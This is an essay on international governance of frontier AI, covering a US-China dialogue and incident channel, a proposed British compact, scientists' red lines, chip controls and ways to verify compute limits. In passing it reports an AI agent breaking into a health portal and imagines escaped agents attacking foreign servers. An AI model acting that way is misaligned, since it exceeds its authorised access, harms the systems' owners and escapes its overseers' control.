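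An evaluator that cannot block a release may achieve little. OpenAI has proposed a national framework in which CAISI, the government's testing office, must examine models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency that missed the deadline would therefore restrain nobody. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster than private assessment firms, which don't yet exist.

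Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Democrats won the midterm elections, but Trump can veto a bill, and on 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Even if he signed one, the law would apply to Mistral or Alibaba only when they did business in the United States.

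### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Only the Chinese government can bind DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House says "Super Intelligence" where China says "AI". Two days later, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

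The channel could be useful in an accident. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese servers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. A quick call could prevent that. Both governments benefit from the channel whichever is ahead, and it requires neither to slow down. That probably explains why they could agree on it so soon after Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed the lab heads' appeal.

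But nobody has publicly explained how the channel will work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. By mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*. A line between governments also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

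An international channel also depends on each country first requiring its companies to report accidents at home, because a government can't report what it doesn't know. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health portal in June 2026 and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty unclear. OpenAI did not report an incident in May that involved RubyGems, a library of shared software. China's own reporting rules deal mainly with illegal content.

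Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced a narrower understanding, according to Bessent's account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, that AI should not carry out major military actions without a person involved. None of the results in that report requires a test, defines an incident or limits training.

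The understanding has some value. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding appears to extend that principle to other major operations. But it doesn't affect what a company trains or publishes, and neither side can easily check whether the other complies. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

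*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the policy adviser Paul Triolo, who thought that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models but that any agreement was far off. The two countries had not settled what role governments should play, which models to test, or how to test them. Amodei's minimum request, that neither country use AI to develop biological weapons, avoids most of these questions.

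### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to involve more countries, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

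The G20 includes the United States, China, France and the European Union, so it covers the home countries of all the developers in this comparison. The same principles would apply to Mistral, the Chinese companies and OpenAI. A country other than the two main rivals would have proposed them, which might make the compact easier for Beijing to accept than a plan from an American company.

Its weakness is that the G20 works by consensus and has no means of enforcement. The AI principles it adopted in 2019 have had little visible effect on how fast anyone trains models. Britain's record is mixed. It persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, but in February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according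 to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If other governments wait in the same way, no national laws will support the compact.

The most useful parts of the compact would be disclosure and independent checks. It could commit each government to require incident reports from its developers, a commitment that the channel between Washington and Beijing lacks.

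### Scientists who meet across borders

Scientists can discuss limits that their governments aren't ready to negotiate. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023, among them Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and fund research on verification.

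More than two years before Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI self-improvement, Chinese and Western scientists had agreed that it needs human control. Gao Wen, who rejected a general slowdown, also wanted to restrict systems that rewrite their own goals. An agreement on this one danger may be easier to reach than one on the overall pace of AI development.

The dialogues give outside developers access to safety research and a chance to discuss dangers without committing themselves. This lack of commitment also limits what the dialogues can achieve, because nobody checks whether a company respects the red lines and the scientists can't stop a release. The scientists' influence depends on governments taking up their work.

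Scientists solved much of the problem of detecting nuclear tests before politicians agreed on a treaty. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began to meet at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. The next year, experts appointed by their governments met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of about 170 stations to detect tests. The dialogues on AI could do similar work on verification, but China and the United States have not yet appointed experts to turn that work into a design.

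### Pressure through chips and markets

In Barrett's model, it also takes far more pressure to hold a large group together than a small one. In the example with ten developers, a penalty of 1.5 units for staying outside is enough to keep a fourth member, but keeping all ten takes a penalty of 31.5, more than three-quarters of what each gains from full cooperation.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, penalized countries that did not join. Its members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with them, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

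Governments could do something similar with AI by allowing developers to sell in their markets only if they admit evaluators. This would put some pressure on Alibaba, which kept its Qwen4-Max closed and needs paying customers, and on Mistral, which needs the European market. It would put less pressure on DeepSeek, because anyone can download its models. Governments could still forbid cloud companies from hosting the models of a developer that refused inspection. Few users could run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro without a cloud host, but they could still run smaller models on their own hardware.

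Chip restrictions can put stronger pressure on developers because American companies design the best chips, but the United States already imposes them for other reasons. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten control, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. None of these restrictions ends if China agrees to slow down, so they limit Chinese developers but give them no reason to join an agreement.

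### Asking China to cooperate while restricting its chips

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI, and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

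There is a good precedent for restricting chip sales to China while negotiating with it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. Rivals can cooperate against a shared danger without helping each other in other ways. Supporters of chip controls add that Beijing's promises are hard to verify, and that controls will still give the United States time if China breaks its promises. Amodei, who wants both controls and negotiation, praises the incident hotline in his November essay.

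Chinese officials can reply that the missile treaties left the two sides roughly equal, whereas a speed limit combined with chip controls would keep China behind. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a rare chance to change the balance of technological power and does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. If the chip controls will stay whatever China does, cooperating would not help China on the issue it cares about most.

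The delay model can roughly estimate how much delay each approach would allow. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away, the American lead is six months, and, for illustration, firm chip controls would lengthen that lead to nine months. With those controls, American developers could delay the capability by nine months without China's cooperation, if Chinese progress doesn't depend on theirs. If the United States gave up the extra controls, they could delay it by only six months on their own, but if both countries agreed to work at half speed, the delay would be 12 months.

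Suppose also that China will never agree while the extra controls remain. Giving them up then lengthens the expected delay only if it makes an agreement at least 50% likely. A stricter agreement that slowed development to a quarter of its normal speed would produce a delay of 36 months, so a 10% chance would be enough. Chip controls are therefore easy to defend when the alternative is a modest agreement that China would probably refuse anyway, and harder to defend when a strict and verifiable agreement is achievable.

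As a compromise, the United States could license more chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, and withdraw the licences if the inspections stopped. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn how China used it. But the offer would have to be generous. Bessent said that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best chips they can now buy with a licence, because China is building up its own suppliers. Newer chips are the most likely to interest Beijing, but Washington is least willing to sell those, and Amodei opposes selling advanced chips to China at all.

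### Checking what developers do

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. They can read internal plans, talk to staff and see whether a company uses a new model in its research during a waiting period, which nobody could establish from outside. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but at its own invitation. It is very unlikely that a Chinese laboratory would give Americans the same access as an employee, or that OpenAI would give it to Chinese officials.

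A more limited arrangement could be modelled on arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams checked what left the factories but did not read the missile designs. Inspectors could similarly count a data centre's chips and record how it uses them without seeing a model's weights.

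Counting would start with sales records and each country's list of its large data centres. Inspectors would compare the list with satellite pictures, electricity use and the serial numbers of chips chosen at random. Manufacturers could also build in a way to check a chip's location. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds means that the chip is no more than

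100 × t

kilometres away. A ten-millisecond reply puts it within 1,000 kilometres. The Chip Security bill would require location checks of this general kind for exported chips.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the record matches the snapshots. This could reveal a run that broke an agreed limit, provided the inspectors knew about all the chips.

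Better algorithms make large training runs easier to hide. The 20,000 or so H100 chips needed for a five-month run of 10^26 operations draw about 28 megawatts with cooling, which is hard to conceal. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could get the same result a year later with about 3,300 chips and 5 megawatts, and after two years with fewer than 600 chips. Any limit on the size of training runs would have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller data centres.

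| What an agreement could limit | How to check it | Could it work between rival states? | Experience by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing or selling a dangerous model | Test the public model | Yes, without the other side's consent | American and British agencies have tested Chinese models |
| Number of chips in large data centres | Sales records, satellite pictures, inspections | Probably | No international inspections |
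| Location of exported chips | Timed signals | Yes, if chips have the feature | No treaty uses it |
| Size of training runs | Saved snapshots and partial repeats | Possibly | Research proposals |
| Using new models to improve AI | Evaluators inside the company | Only with deep access | Begun at Anthropic, untested between states |

Rules about release are the easiest to verify across borders. CAISI did not need the Chinese government's permission to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Chinese laboratories can test American models that are on sale. If both governments agreed that nobody should publish a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, each could detect violations on its own, though only after the release. Limits on AI self-improvement, the danger that worries Amodei most, are the hardest to check.

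Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice. The experts' network of stations could detect most nuclear explosions, but small underground ones resembled earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but kept testing underground.
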